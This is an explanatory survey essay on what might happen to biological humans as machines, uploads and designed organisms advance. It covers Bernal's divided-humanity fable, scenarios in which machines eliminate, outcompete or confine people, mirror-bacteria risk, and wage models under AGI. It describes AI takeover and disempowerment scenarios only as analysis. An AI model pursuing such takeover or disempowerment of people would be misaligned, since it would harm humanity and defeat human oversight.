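# The future of biological humans under advanced technology: extinction, preservation or transformation

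## The question and its possible answers

Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists have all written about what would happen to biological humans, meaning people with living human bodies and brains, if engineered systems (artificial intelligence, robots, computer copies of human minds, designed organisms) came to do everything such people do, better and more cheaply. Forecasts range from extinction to survival in small protected populations to a comfortable life on inherited property. Some writers expect people to alter themselves until few or no unaltered humans remain. The literature consists mostly of arguments from present trends, and many of its numbers are guesses.

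Samuel Butler conjectured in the 1860s that machines might one day supplant their makers. Most of the outcomes discussed today already appear in the last chapter of *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (1929) by J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and molecular biologist who was also a committed Marxist.

### Bernal's divided humanity

Bernal asked readers to take his account of the scheme "as a fable". It begins with an eminent physiologist whose body is damaged beyond repair in an accident, and who must give up either the body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood and connect its nerves to instruments. In time, people routinely have the operation after an ordinary life of sixty to a hundred and twenty years. Each becomes a short, rigid cylinder with a brain floating inside it, an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system, eyes that look into telescopes and microscopes,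 and limbs like a crustacean's. Later, electrical links between brains produce compound minds that outlive their members.

Bernal leaned towards the view that only some people would go through with this and the species would divide. His first reason was an analogy with evolution, which seldom moves every creature from one way of living to another. More fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He saw a weakness in the comparison, because humanity had become virtually a single society and no new type had ever arisen from the middle of one.

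Past aristocracies had either fallen or seen their advantages spread to everyone else, which seemed to be evidence against him too. He replied that aristocrats had differed only superficially from other people and had not kept moving ahead. Scientists who rebuilt their own bodies would differ physically, so nobody could become like them by copying their manners. He guessed that the scientists and those who thought like them would make up about ten per cent of the world's population. Separating them would also be easier than changing everybody, and would provoke less hostility. The majority, given peace and plenty, might leave the enthusiasts alone and not notice the scale of the change until it was too late to stop it.

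In earlier chapters, Bernal also expected most people to find the changes repulsive, as he admitted he did while imagining them. He predicted a conflict between "humanizers" and "mechanizers" that a split could settle without either side winning. Space travel would then physically separate the two groups. A being without most of its body would need far less oxygen and food, so Bernal thought conditions off the Earth would favour it over an organic human.

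Bernal saw two obstacles to such a split. The first was that science depends on other people. Large experiments need money, technicians and routine workers, and theoretical work needs first-class minds, which only a widely educated population can supply. The second was that scientists feel they belong to humanity, and Bernal held that a split was impossible while individual scientists kept that feeling. He expected both obstacles to weaken. Scientific corporations would come to control their own funds and might grow almost into independent states, scientific institutions would gradually become the government under socialism, and a new kind of education would teach everyone else to rank scientific values above moral or political ones. The argument for a split depends heavily on these political predictions. Machines capable of research would also weaken the first obstacle, since they could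 supply both the labour and the intelligence.

The chapter then turns to the people left behind. If one world did not have room for both kinds, the better organised beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others, in self-defence, until the others were no longer a serious inconvenience. Or the mechanised branch might move into space and leave the Earth to the old kind. The planet could then become "a human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment. Bernal allowed that the same events could also be described differently, with "the humanity that counts" changing as a whole and leaving behind only those too stupid or stubborn to follow. In his longest view, the inheritance of the original human line dwindles away, perhaps surviving as a curious relic.

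The step to reducing numbers is the least well supported. A few pages earlier, he describes an untransformed majority that psychological management keeps docile and content. Such a population poses little threat, so the appeal to self-defence needs some other ground, such as competition for land or energy. The only one he offers is the remark about room.

Bernal gave his scheme, "or something like it", "about an even chance" of coming true. This estimate covers the whole development, including the colonisation of space, the mechanised body and the appearance of one or more new species. He gave no separate odds for the split, the reduction in numbers or the zoo. He supported the estimate with an analysis of causes at work in 1929, not a calculation. In a foreword of November 1968, he wrote that the book still had validity but that the last chapters needed the most alteration.

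Bernal raised the objection himself that an ordinary human could perhaps work the same machines without surgery, and he made two replies. The first was that a newly transformed person might well perform worse than a healthy one but would be better off than a dead one. The second was that the inherited human body and mind would sooner or later limit further development, and the mechanised person would then have the advantage. The first reply gives only the dying a reason to volunteer. The second is hard to square with Bernal's own description, in which the person in the cylinder thinks with the same brain as before and anyone can operate the remote limbs and sense organs, which belong only to whoever is using them at the moment. Any large mental advantage must therefore come from the later stage, when brains join together. Bernal also conceded that altering the body would change the mind unpredictably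 and might "wreck the whole organism".

The objection is a good one against the cylinder, but it doesn't rule out the compound mind. It also assumes that machines need an operator. The electronic computer appears only in the 1968 foreword, as a device for guidance and communications. A machine that plans and decides for itself would make both the surgery and the operator unnecessary. Unaltered people could then keep their bodies but lose their role in running the world.

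### Terms

A **biological human** is a person whose living human body and brain have not been substantially redesigned. This includes someone with a pacemaker but excludes Bernal's cylinder, which contains a living human brain but almost nothing else of the body. The boundary between these cases is vague, and where a writer draws it can determine whether a given future counts as survival.

An **upload** is a computer emulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the basic idea as scanning the brain's structure and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing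 their internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Mind uploading is a long way off. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any organism's neurons at once at the level of individual cells and spikes. A separate question is whether a perfect upload would be the same person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that the copy inherits the original's traits and then develops through its own experiences.

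In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a **superintelligence** as something that would be far more effective than a human brain in practically all intellectual endeavours, including strategy, scientific analysis and technological invention. The definition concerns only performance and leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what it would want.

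A **singleton** is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. In Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), that power can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and they may contain many kinds of people with different goals.

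**Extinction** means that no living biological humans remain, even if something else has replaced them. Bostrom points out that this can happen either because the species turns into something too different to count as *Homo sapiens* or because it dies out without continuing in any form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, and that a population unable to reproduce is not extinct while any of its members live.

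**Disempowerment** means humans survive but no longer have a say in how the world is run, though they might be numerous, healthy and rich. Sienicki and Sienicki call it permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. Depending on machines or temporarily handing decisions to them does not qualify.

### The range of outcomes

Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, summarises twelve scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Conquerors", machines get rid of people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful machine keeps some people, who lament their fate. In "Libertarian Utopia", property rights let humans, uploads and superintelligences live side by side. In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligence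 and use what it produces. The scenarios differ mainly in who rules and how, and in a few, nobody ever builds a superintelligence. The table below sorts futures by what happens to living people, because different political orders can leave them in the same position.

| Outcome | What happens | Do living biological humans remain? | Do they hold power? | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
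| Killed | Violence, disease or the loss of a habitable environment ends human lives | None, if the killing is complete | No | Perhaps; it may be a side effect of another aim |
| Not replaced by births | People live out their lives but have too few children | Not in the end | Possibly, until the last generations | Usually not, though a ruler could plan it |
| Outcompeted | People cannot earn or hold the resources they need to live | Few or none | No | Nobody need intend it |
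| Kept in reserves | A stronger party protects a limited population | Yes | No, or only over local affairs | Yes, the keepers do |
| Stored or simulated | Records, uploads or simulated people remain | Not as part of this outcome | No, though uploads might | Yes, whoever makes or keeps the copies does |
| Living on property | People live on the returns from what they own | Yes | Some, while others respect their ownership | Usually, through law or agreement |
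| Modified | People alter themselves or their children, step by step | Eventually few or none unmodified | Their altered descendants may | Each step, yes; the total, not necessarily |
| Still in charge | People direct or limit the machines | Yes | Yes | Usually, and someone must keep it up |

These outcomes can follow one another or occur in different places at the same time. In Bernal's zoo scenario, unmodified humans live in a reserve on Earth while modified descendants live in space. A population living comfortably on its property might later die out because it has too few children, or because it loses the property and can't buy food.

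The outcome for humans depends less on intention than popular accounts of hostile machines suggest, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes several arguments for this. Bostrom observed that human bodies are made of useful resources and that people depend on many more, so a machine that put those resources to other uses could cause extinction. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through hostility. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a process in which several interacting social systems each move away from human influence, with no single actor responsible. In the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts, the danger is that humans are outcompeted, which also requires no ill will. Preserving humans in a reserve does depend on intention, because their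 protector must keep choosing to protect them.

### Forecasts, arrangements and values

Bernal opened his book by distinguishing "the future of desire and the future of fate", and complained that human reason had never learnt to separate them. He did not always separate them himself. In the last chapter he presented the human zoo as a probable outcome but also recommended it as one that should please both scientists and humanists, and by writing of "the humanity that counts" he included a judgement of worth in a forecast.

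The debate about AI contains the same mixture. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, groups forecasts and evaluations of AI as humanity's protector or successor under one theme. One argument there is that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, preserving something of humanity even if humanity on Earth ends. Even if a spacecraft could carry these things, the argument leaves open whether anyone would send one and whether a capsule of DNA would preserve what people care about.

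The default outcome is what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, and identifying it requires forecasting. Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological effort never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. An argument that machines will replace humans, and not just that they could, therefore needs a further premise about competition, choice or accident.

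The alternatives people could arrange depend on power and institutions. A reserve that competition would destroy might last as long as a singleton enforced its boundaries, and Bostrom suggests that a singleton could deliberately change which kinds of beings evolution favours. He thinks Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but warns that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

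Whether an outcome would be good is a moral question that forecasts cannot answer. Philosophers dispute whether the end of biological humans would be a catastrophe even if capable successors carried on. The usual definitions of existential disaster do not settle this dispute. In Bostrom's sense, such a disaster either annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, and replacement by flourishing machine descendants might do neither. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction as existential in the scenarios they assess, on the stated assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who accepts successors as a continuation of humanity would have to revise this classification.

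## How machines and living things compare physically

Forecasts in which machines outcompete people usually start from the claim that unmodified living things cannot keep up with engineered systems. Moravec (1993) argued for this claim in *The Age of Robots* by comparing evolution with engineering. Natural selection improves a species by small, undirected steps, so no animal could suddenly acquire an iron skeleton or silicon neurons. Engineers can change the material and keep the design, as when bridge builders moved from stone to iron but kept the arch, or when radio makers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors but kept the basic circuit plan.

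This gives engineered systems more room to improve, but how far ahead they are now varies a great deal from one quantity to another.

### Speed

The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. Signals in copper wire and optical fibre travel at roughly 200 million metres per second, more than a million times faster. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 times a second and compares it with a processor running at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million.

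Electronic components may be ten million times faster than neurons, but electronic thinking isn't necessarily faster by the same ratio. A neuron combines inputs from thousands of others, and some 86 billion neurons work at once, while a transistor only switches on or off. The time taken to finish a task is a better guide. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than skilled people on the tasks they complete. Much of that gain comes from taking fewer steps, such as writing a program in one go. In software work, the speed advantage has so far been up to about tenfold, far smaller than the difference between components.

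The main benefit of fast signals may be that they allow a machine to be much larger than a brain. At best, a nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. A signal in a cable crosses a hundred-metre building in half a millionth of a second. A machine could therefore fill a data centre and still pass messages between its parts faster than a brain can.

### Energy and sunlight

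A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used in large numbers since 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at the precision common in AI work. Nobody has measured the brain's output in the same units, so it is not known which is more energy-efficient.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. He compared its edge and motion detection with similar computer vision programs and put the retina at a billion computations a second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him ten trillion, or 10^13. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, cites an earlier estimate of Moravec's that was ten times higher. He also gives his own estimate of 10^16 to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire.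 The table divides each figure by the brain's 20 watts and compares the result with the H100.

| Assumed brain output (operations per second) | Basis | Work per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Retina, Moravec in 1993 | The chip does about 3 times more |
| 10^14 | Retina, Moravec's earlier figure | The brain does about 3.5 times more |
| 10^16 | Synapses, Bostrom's lower figure | The brain does about 350 times more |
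| 10^17 | Synapses, Bostrom's higher figure | The brain does about 3,500 times more |

The common claim that brains are thousands of times more efficient than computers therefore depends on an estimate at the top of this range. The calculation also makes the chip look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the power used by cooling and the rest of the computer.

Comparing the energy used for a particular job avoids the guess. Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text request to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. A person who spent ten minutes writing an equivalent answer would use about fourteen times as much energy in the brain alone. Many requests are trivial, however, and an agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more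 than the median request. For short written answers, the machine probably already uses less energy than a person.

Machines also collect energy from sunlight more efficiently than plants do. Commercial solar panels turn about 20 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity. Blankenship, Tiede and colleagues, in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies* (2011), found that crops typically store no more than 1 per cent as plant matter. Because plants store energy as fuel while a panel's current must be used at once, they made the comparison fairer by considering panels that split water to make hydrogen, which would store about 10 per cent.

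As a rough calculation, suppose sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A whole human body, which needs about 100 watts, would require 50 square metres of crops even if every part of the plants were edible. An H100 would require about 18 square metres of solar panels. Any competition for land would depend on both the brain's low power use and the fact that farming wastes most of the sunlight.

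### Training, copying and repair

A person takes about twenty years to become a trained adult, and the next person has to start again. A trained program is a file, so it can be copied along with everything it has learnt. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, can be transferred in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second.

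Training a large language model takes far more energy than a human body uses while growing up. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimates that OpenAI used 1,287 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3, a model small by today's standards. A human body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. But the developer trains the model only once and can spread that energy over any number of copies.

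Copying software onto a computer that already exists takes thirteen minutes. In good conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* can divide in about twenty minutes, and in that time it builds its offspring's entire body from common materials at ordinary temperatures. Larger organisms heal wounds and continually replace worn-out cells. A chip factory needs extremely pure materials and machine tools that take thousands of suppliers to build, and a chip that breaks usually stays broken.

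No machine industry can yet reproduce itself without people. To do so, it would need what engineers call closure, the ability to make all its own parts, collect all its own energy and supply all the information needed to build and run another copy. Moravec imagined a small "seed" landing on an asteroid and growing into a facility of almost any size. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) had already described a similar scheme for the Moon, with a seed factory of about 100 tonnes. Nobody has built a seed factory, and even NASA's design relied on importing some of the parts that are hardest to make, such as electronics, from Earth.

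### Space

Moravec wrote that the sunlit vacuum of space is "as benign for mechanics, electronics and optics as it is lethal" for organic chemistry. He was right about active human life, since a person in a vacuum loses consciousness within about fifteen seconds. The longest single stay in orbit, inside a supplied and pressurised station, is 437 days.

Some other organisms tolerate space much better than humans do. Jönsson and colleagues, in *Tardigrades survive exposure to space in low Earth orbit* (2008), dried out these millimetre-long animals, exposed them to space for ten days and revived many of them. Few of those also exposed to the Sun's full ultraviolet light survived. The animals were dormant throughout, so the experiment does not show that they could live actively in space.

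Space is far less hostile to electronics than to people, but its radiation can still damage electronics. A dose of four or five gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, kills about half of the people who receive it if they are not treated. Ordinary commercial chips often fail between tens and hundreds of gray, and specially hardened ones tolerate thousands. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* also survives thousands, because it reassembles its broken DNA.

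NASA's Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, was still sending data in 2025. No human crew could have made that journey. But Voyager has had a lot of help from engineers on Earth, who spent months working out how to move code elsewhere when one of its memory chips failed. Its nuclear power source is also running down. At its present speed, it would need about 75,000 years to travel the distance to the nearest star, so an interstellar machine would have to repair itself or travel much faster.

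### Beating life at a task and taking its place

Aircraft fly faster and higher than any bird, but they have not replaced birds, because they don't eat insects or nest in trees. An organism's niche is the set of conditions and resources that allow its population to live and reproduce. A rival that does one of the organism's jobs better will not take over that niche unless it also uses the same resources and keeps itself going from one generation to the next.

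Chess programs have taken over a human task without using any of the food, water or land that chess players live on. Moravec described two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University that played at grandmaster level in the early 1990s, when the only robots that could move the pieces were complex and unreliable. Far stronger programs now run on phones, and people still play chess.

To displace people from their niche without human help, an engineered system would need to mine, refine, manufacture, generate power, make repairs and defend what it held. If it depends on people for any of these, it can grow only while they cooperate. But farms and cities displace birds without being able to do everything birds do. Similarly, a partly automated industry under human direction could crowd out other humans well before it could run on its own.

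Machines might also occupy different places from people. Moravec expected automated factories to move to sites that people find too hot, dry, poisonous or remote, and later into space. Tolerating harsh conditions would make machines stronger competitors overall, but it would weaken one reason to compete for farmland. How long this effect lasted would depend on how much they expanded.

### Mirror-image bacteria

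Designed organisms could avoid the problem of closure, because cells already reproduce. Among such organisms, mirror life worries biologists most. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, but none exists.

Adamala and 37 co-authors describe the danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024). Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many of the viruses and microbes that keep bacterial numbers down find their targets the same way. A mirror bacterium might evade much of this recognition. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems with little to check it. The group, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells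 themselves, recommended that nobody make one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, since most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients have no handedness, but it is uncertain whether those would support rapid growth outside a laboratory. The evidence on immunity is also indirect, because it comes from separate mirror molecules and not from a living mirror cell. The biochemist Ting Zhu, writing in *Nature* in 2025, objected more to possible restrictions than to the biology. He argued that a complete mirror organism is still remote, and that restrictions should not stop research on mirror molecules that might become useful medicines.

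If the concern is correct, a designed organism could cause a catastrophe without outperforming ordinary life at anything. It might grow more slowly than its natural relatives and still spread, because fewer things would eat or infect it. The usual comparisons of speed and efficiency would not reveal this danger. The argument does not apply to machines, which have nothing like a bacterium's ability to multiply unaided.

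### Machine ability in late 2026

METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, timed on human experts, that a model should complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), using longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original tasks were mostly software jobs with automatic scoring, and the people it timed were new to the project, so they took longer than an experienced employee would. Models did worse where the work needed judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated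 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For AI research itself, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone in October succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and on 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80 per cent success, the horizon for real in-house work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine at Google. METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Humans still directed the work. METR's *Independent Assessment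 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Robots have progressed more slowly than programs, and Moravec offered an explanation in 1993. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has organised large parts of the brain for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it, so it should be easier for a machine to match. He still expected general-purpose robots to reach factories, warehouses and some homes between 2000 and 2010, learning robots in the following decade, and robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040.

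Computing power arrived ahead of Moravec's schedule, but the robots came late. If one counts an arithmetic operation as an instruction, a single H100 chip has about 300 times the computing power he allotted to the human-level robots of the 2030s. In 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence announced in *π0.5: a VLA with Open-World Generalization* that its system could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The company acknowledged that the system did not always succeed at the first attempt. Moravec had expected household robots to have roughly this range of skills by 2010. Capable robots evidently required more than computing power, which should lower confidence in any forecast that uses a hardware trend to predict when they will arrive.

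### What is measured, extrapolated and assumed

Engineers and biologists have measured the speeds of signals and switches, the power that brains and chips draw, and the efficiency of crops and solar panels. Machines lead on most of these measures, though a brain needs far less power than an AI chip. The difference in copying times is also well established, provided that the computers to run the copies already exist. Estimates of the brain's operations per second span a ten-thousandfold range, so comparisons of computing efficiency between brains and machines are just as uncertain.

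People who expect machines to do all human work soon are extrapolating from the kinds of task on which machines are easiest to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warns that it may not extend to other kinds of work. The measurements can also be very imprecise. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Forecasts of future hardware are even more speculative. Bostrom cites Eric Drexler's design for a computer that would be the size of a sugar cube, excluding its cooling and power supply, and carry out 10^21 instructions a second. The design, which exists only on paper, would equal ten thousand brains on the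 highest estimate above.

Two further premises are assumptions. The first is that a machine can do everything a brain does. Bostrom takes it as given that a suitable computer could be conscious, but admits that this is somewhat controversial. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, rejects it. He accepts that machines may surpass people on almost every measure, but holds that real emotion, and the ethics that depends on it, requires a central nervous system that nobody can manufacture or simulate. His argument is philosophical, and he offers no experimental evidence. Even if he is right, machines could still outproduce people or use up their land. The second assumption is that machine industry will eventually achieve closure. Living cells show that physics permits self-reproducing systems, but nobody has shown that an industry of chips, motors and solar panels can become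 one, or how long that would take.

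## Earning a living and owning property alongside machines

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) described competition between humans and machines as a market. He imagined a future in which machine industry has turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Programs at least as clever as people live there beside uploads in simulated bodies, and all of them buy memory and computing time with their earnings. Some convert raw matter into new computing capacity, some solve engineering problems, and others work as agents, bankers or artists. Those that cannot cover their running costs "eventually shrink and disappear", or merge with other ventures. Moravec thought the closest present-day parallel was the growth and failure of companies.

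A human mind would probably do badly in this market. Artificial minds handle data directly, but an uploaded human mind has to see other programs as animals or demons and account entries as gold coins. It pays for the machinery that creates these pictures and the machinery that interprets them. Moravec compared it to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. A few uploads might earn a living by making "human-flavored art", but many others would feel pressure to strip out their simulated bodies and then parts of their minds.

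Moravec guessed elsewhere in the essay that a human mind would fit into 10^15 bits and that simulating a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much. If memory were the main expense, an upload with a fully simulated body and surroundings would have to earn about a thousand times as much as one without. A simulation that left out whatever the upload did not notice would be cheaper.

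Moravec describes a market in which nobody has savings, a pension or a protector. But a mind that owned its computer memory outright would not have to earn money to rent it. Biological humans have different costs from uploads because they need food, water and housing. Whether they could survive in such an economy therefore depends on what they could earn from work, what they own and what they must buy.

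### Comparative advantage and a living wage

The usual reply to fears about machine competition is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on the work that requires it to give up the least other work. The principle does not guarantee that either party will earn enough to live on.

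Suppose a machine worker costs $1 a day in total, and anyone can get another copy at that price. A human needs $5 a day to live. The machine can write ten reports or assemble ten toys in a day, while the human can write two reports or assemble eight toys. Because more machines are always available, competition keeps the price of a report or a toy at ten cents.

A human working alone can make either eight toys or two reports, so each report means giving up four toys. In the market, one toy trades for one report, so the human does better to make eight toys and exchange them for eight reports. An employer who pays the human 75 cents a day gets toys that would cost 80 cents to make with machines. Both sides gain, but the daily wage is still $4.25 less than the human needs to stay alive.

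No employer would pay more than 80 cents, because that much machine time produces the same toys. To earn $5, the human would have to make as many toys as five machines. If machines were scarce and renting one cost $10 a day, an employer would pay the same human up to $8. Whether people can live on their wages therefore depends on the price of machine time compared with the price of human necessities.

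Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point in general terms, arguing that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), adds that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Owners did not keep workhorses whose labour was worth less than their hay. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. The comparison with people is imperfect, however, because people can own shares and vote.

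The $5 in the example needs explaining, because machines that make toys and reports so cheaply should make food cheaper too, and people could feed themselves by their own work before the machines arrived. Economists disagree about wages partly because they disagree about what would stop people from continuing to feed themselves that way.

### Two models of wages

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo thinks people could carry on much as before in most circumstances. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Growth eventually stalls without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, but can continue without supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. If only humans did some of the bottleneck work, their output would stay flat while machine output grew, and this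 would limit the growth of the whole economy. It would then be profitable to automate those jobs too. Some supplementary work might stay with people.

In this model, nobody earns more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of total income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations a second for a brain and 10^54 for all the computers that might eventually exist. On those figures, the work of eight billion people would bring in less than one part in 10^26 of all income.

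He nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before. If a small, representative group of workers moved into a zone without AI, they would work by the old methods and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, which already uses its resources as productively as possible, this move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore already produce, and earn, at least as much outside the zone. The proof covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose heavily when machines can do their jobs. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading his paper as a formal version of an old argument that humans, though vastly superior to ants, might gain by trading with them because this would free some human time for better uses.

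Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone needs a finite resource that machines also use, such as land. He expects the harm to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also calculates that the total of wages and returns on land would still rise, which is reassuring mainly for landowners.

Barnett's pessimism starts from this exception. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

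Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to one. A worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker, which comes to aY/L. Barnett assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace people in every kind of work, so each new machine worker counts as additional labour.

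With illustrative exponents of a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, wages fall by 94 per cent if machines increase the labour supply a thousandfold and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling A would cancel that loss. Barnett accepts that technological progress could keep wages up for many years.

The outlook is worse when wages are measured in land. The rent on a unit of land is cY/W, so dividing the wage by the rent gives (a/c) × (W/L), which doesn't depend on technology or capital. If the labour supply grows a thousandfold on the same land, a day's wage rents a thousandth as much land. This is how food could cost $5 a day while toys cost ten cents. Higher yields would help, but probably not enough. Solar hydrogen stores ten times as much of the sunlight as crops do, so even a perfect method of turning it into food would save only about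 nine-tenths of the land.

In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, people starved, labour became scarce and wages recovered. Barnett points out that machines would replace the workers who died, so wages could fall to the machines' running costs, which could be much lower than human subsistence. He guesses there is roughly a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

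The two guesses rest on different arguments. The long-run guess rests on the argument that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, which is hardly credible. But technology could improve for a long time before reaching a limit, so this argument lends little support to the 20-year guess. For the near term, Barnett relies on machine workers multiplying faster than railways and factories, though he admits that machines might speed up construction too.

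Rising wages in the meantime would not show that people can keep earning a living from work. According to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, wages may rise until automation reaches some threshold and then suddenly collapse. Korinek adds that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. This finding is good evidence about machines that needed operators but is of little use for predicting the effect of machines that don't.

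### Work that people might want from people

Some customers might keep paying for work done by a human. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests the "relational sector" as one candidate for what stays scarce. This is roughly work, such as care or live performance, in which part of the value comes from dealing with a person.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a vastly superior medical system because it lacked empathy. In his model, a machine can make up for lacking empathy with more computing power, so the wages of therapists and nurses have a ceiling like everyone else's. The argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but less so for football matches, where spectators pay to watch people play. If customers will not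 accept a machine at any price, the wage has no such ceiling and depends on how much they can afford.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec had already identified a problem with relying on human services for income. He expected that almost all humans might eventually work to amuse other humans while robots ran farming and manufacturing. Today, people who work in those industries spend some of their pay on services, and service workers use that money to buy food. Moravec argued that robots would not spend money on amusements, so it would accumulate in the automated industries. A barber and a singer could keep paying each other, but once they spent the money on food from a robot farm, it would not return to them. They would need customers with another source of income, most obviously the farm's owners. Human services could spread income from property more widely, but could not replace it unless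 machines also bought them.

### Hanson's retired humans

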